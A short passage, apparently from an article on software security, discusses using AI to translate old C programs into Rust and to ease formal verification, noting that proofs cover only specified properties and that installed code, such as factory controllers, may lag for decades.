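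Safer code would leave fewer flaws that need these remedies. Potter and colleagues propose using AI to translate old C programs into languages such as Rust, which prevent many common memory errors. They also hope that AI will reduce the work needed for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, such as never letting one user read another's data. Specialists spent tens of person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, and changing a verified program can require new proofs.

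AI could do much of that work, but a proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and a translation has to preserve everything that users rely on. Owners also get the verified or translated code only when they install or buy the new version. A factory that replaces its controllers every 20 years could still be running today's code in the 2040s.
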